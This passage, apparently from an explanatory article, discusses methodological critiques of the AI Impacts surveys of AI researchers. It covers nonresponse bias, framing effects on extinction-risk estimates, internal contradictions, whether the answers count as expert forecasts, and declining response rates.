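Researchers concerned about AI might also have been more eager to reply. Grace answers that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. She relies most on a comparison within the sample, in which respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the result, though it can't rule out other differences between people who replied and people who didn't.

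However, one known bias probably made the 2023 survey's HLMI date slightly later than a balanced sample would have. People who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to take part, and they expected HLMI earlier and gave higher risk estimates.

A more basic doubt is whether people can give meaningful numbers for such events at all. In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues first showed people examples of very unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. Grace points out that she knows of only one such result, and that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would have typed 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Those points are reasonable, but an effect of that size would be far larger than every other framing effect in the survey, so the study is worth repeating.

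The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *AI Impacts Survey* that the 2023 round was "full of contradictions". AI Impacts doesn't dispute this. It keeps asking the same questions in several ways so that readers can see the inconsistencies, which it reports beside the results.

Other critics have objected to presenting the answers as expert forecasts, because researchers who know how to train a neural network don't necessarily know when machines will outperform surgeons. Grace replies that governments already act on guesses about AI when they decide to regulate or accelerate it, and that many fairly well-informed guesses are often better than a single unstated one. She also thinks it is useful to know that researchers are uncertain, since people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried. Her replies defend asking the question but give no reason to trust the predicted dates.

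The response rate has become harder to defend as it has fallen, from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Grace notes that large surveys of specialists often get around 10%, and that a comparable 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. One reader of the 2023 results suggested inviting perhaps 4,000 people chosen at random and paying each $100 instead of $50. AI Impacts had already tried $100 the year before, and if anything it had lowered the response rate.
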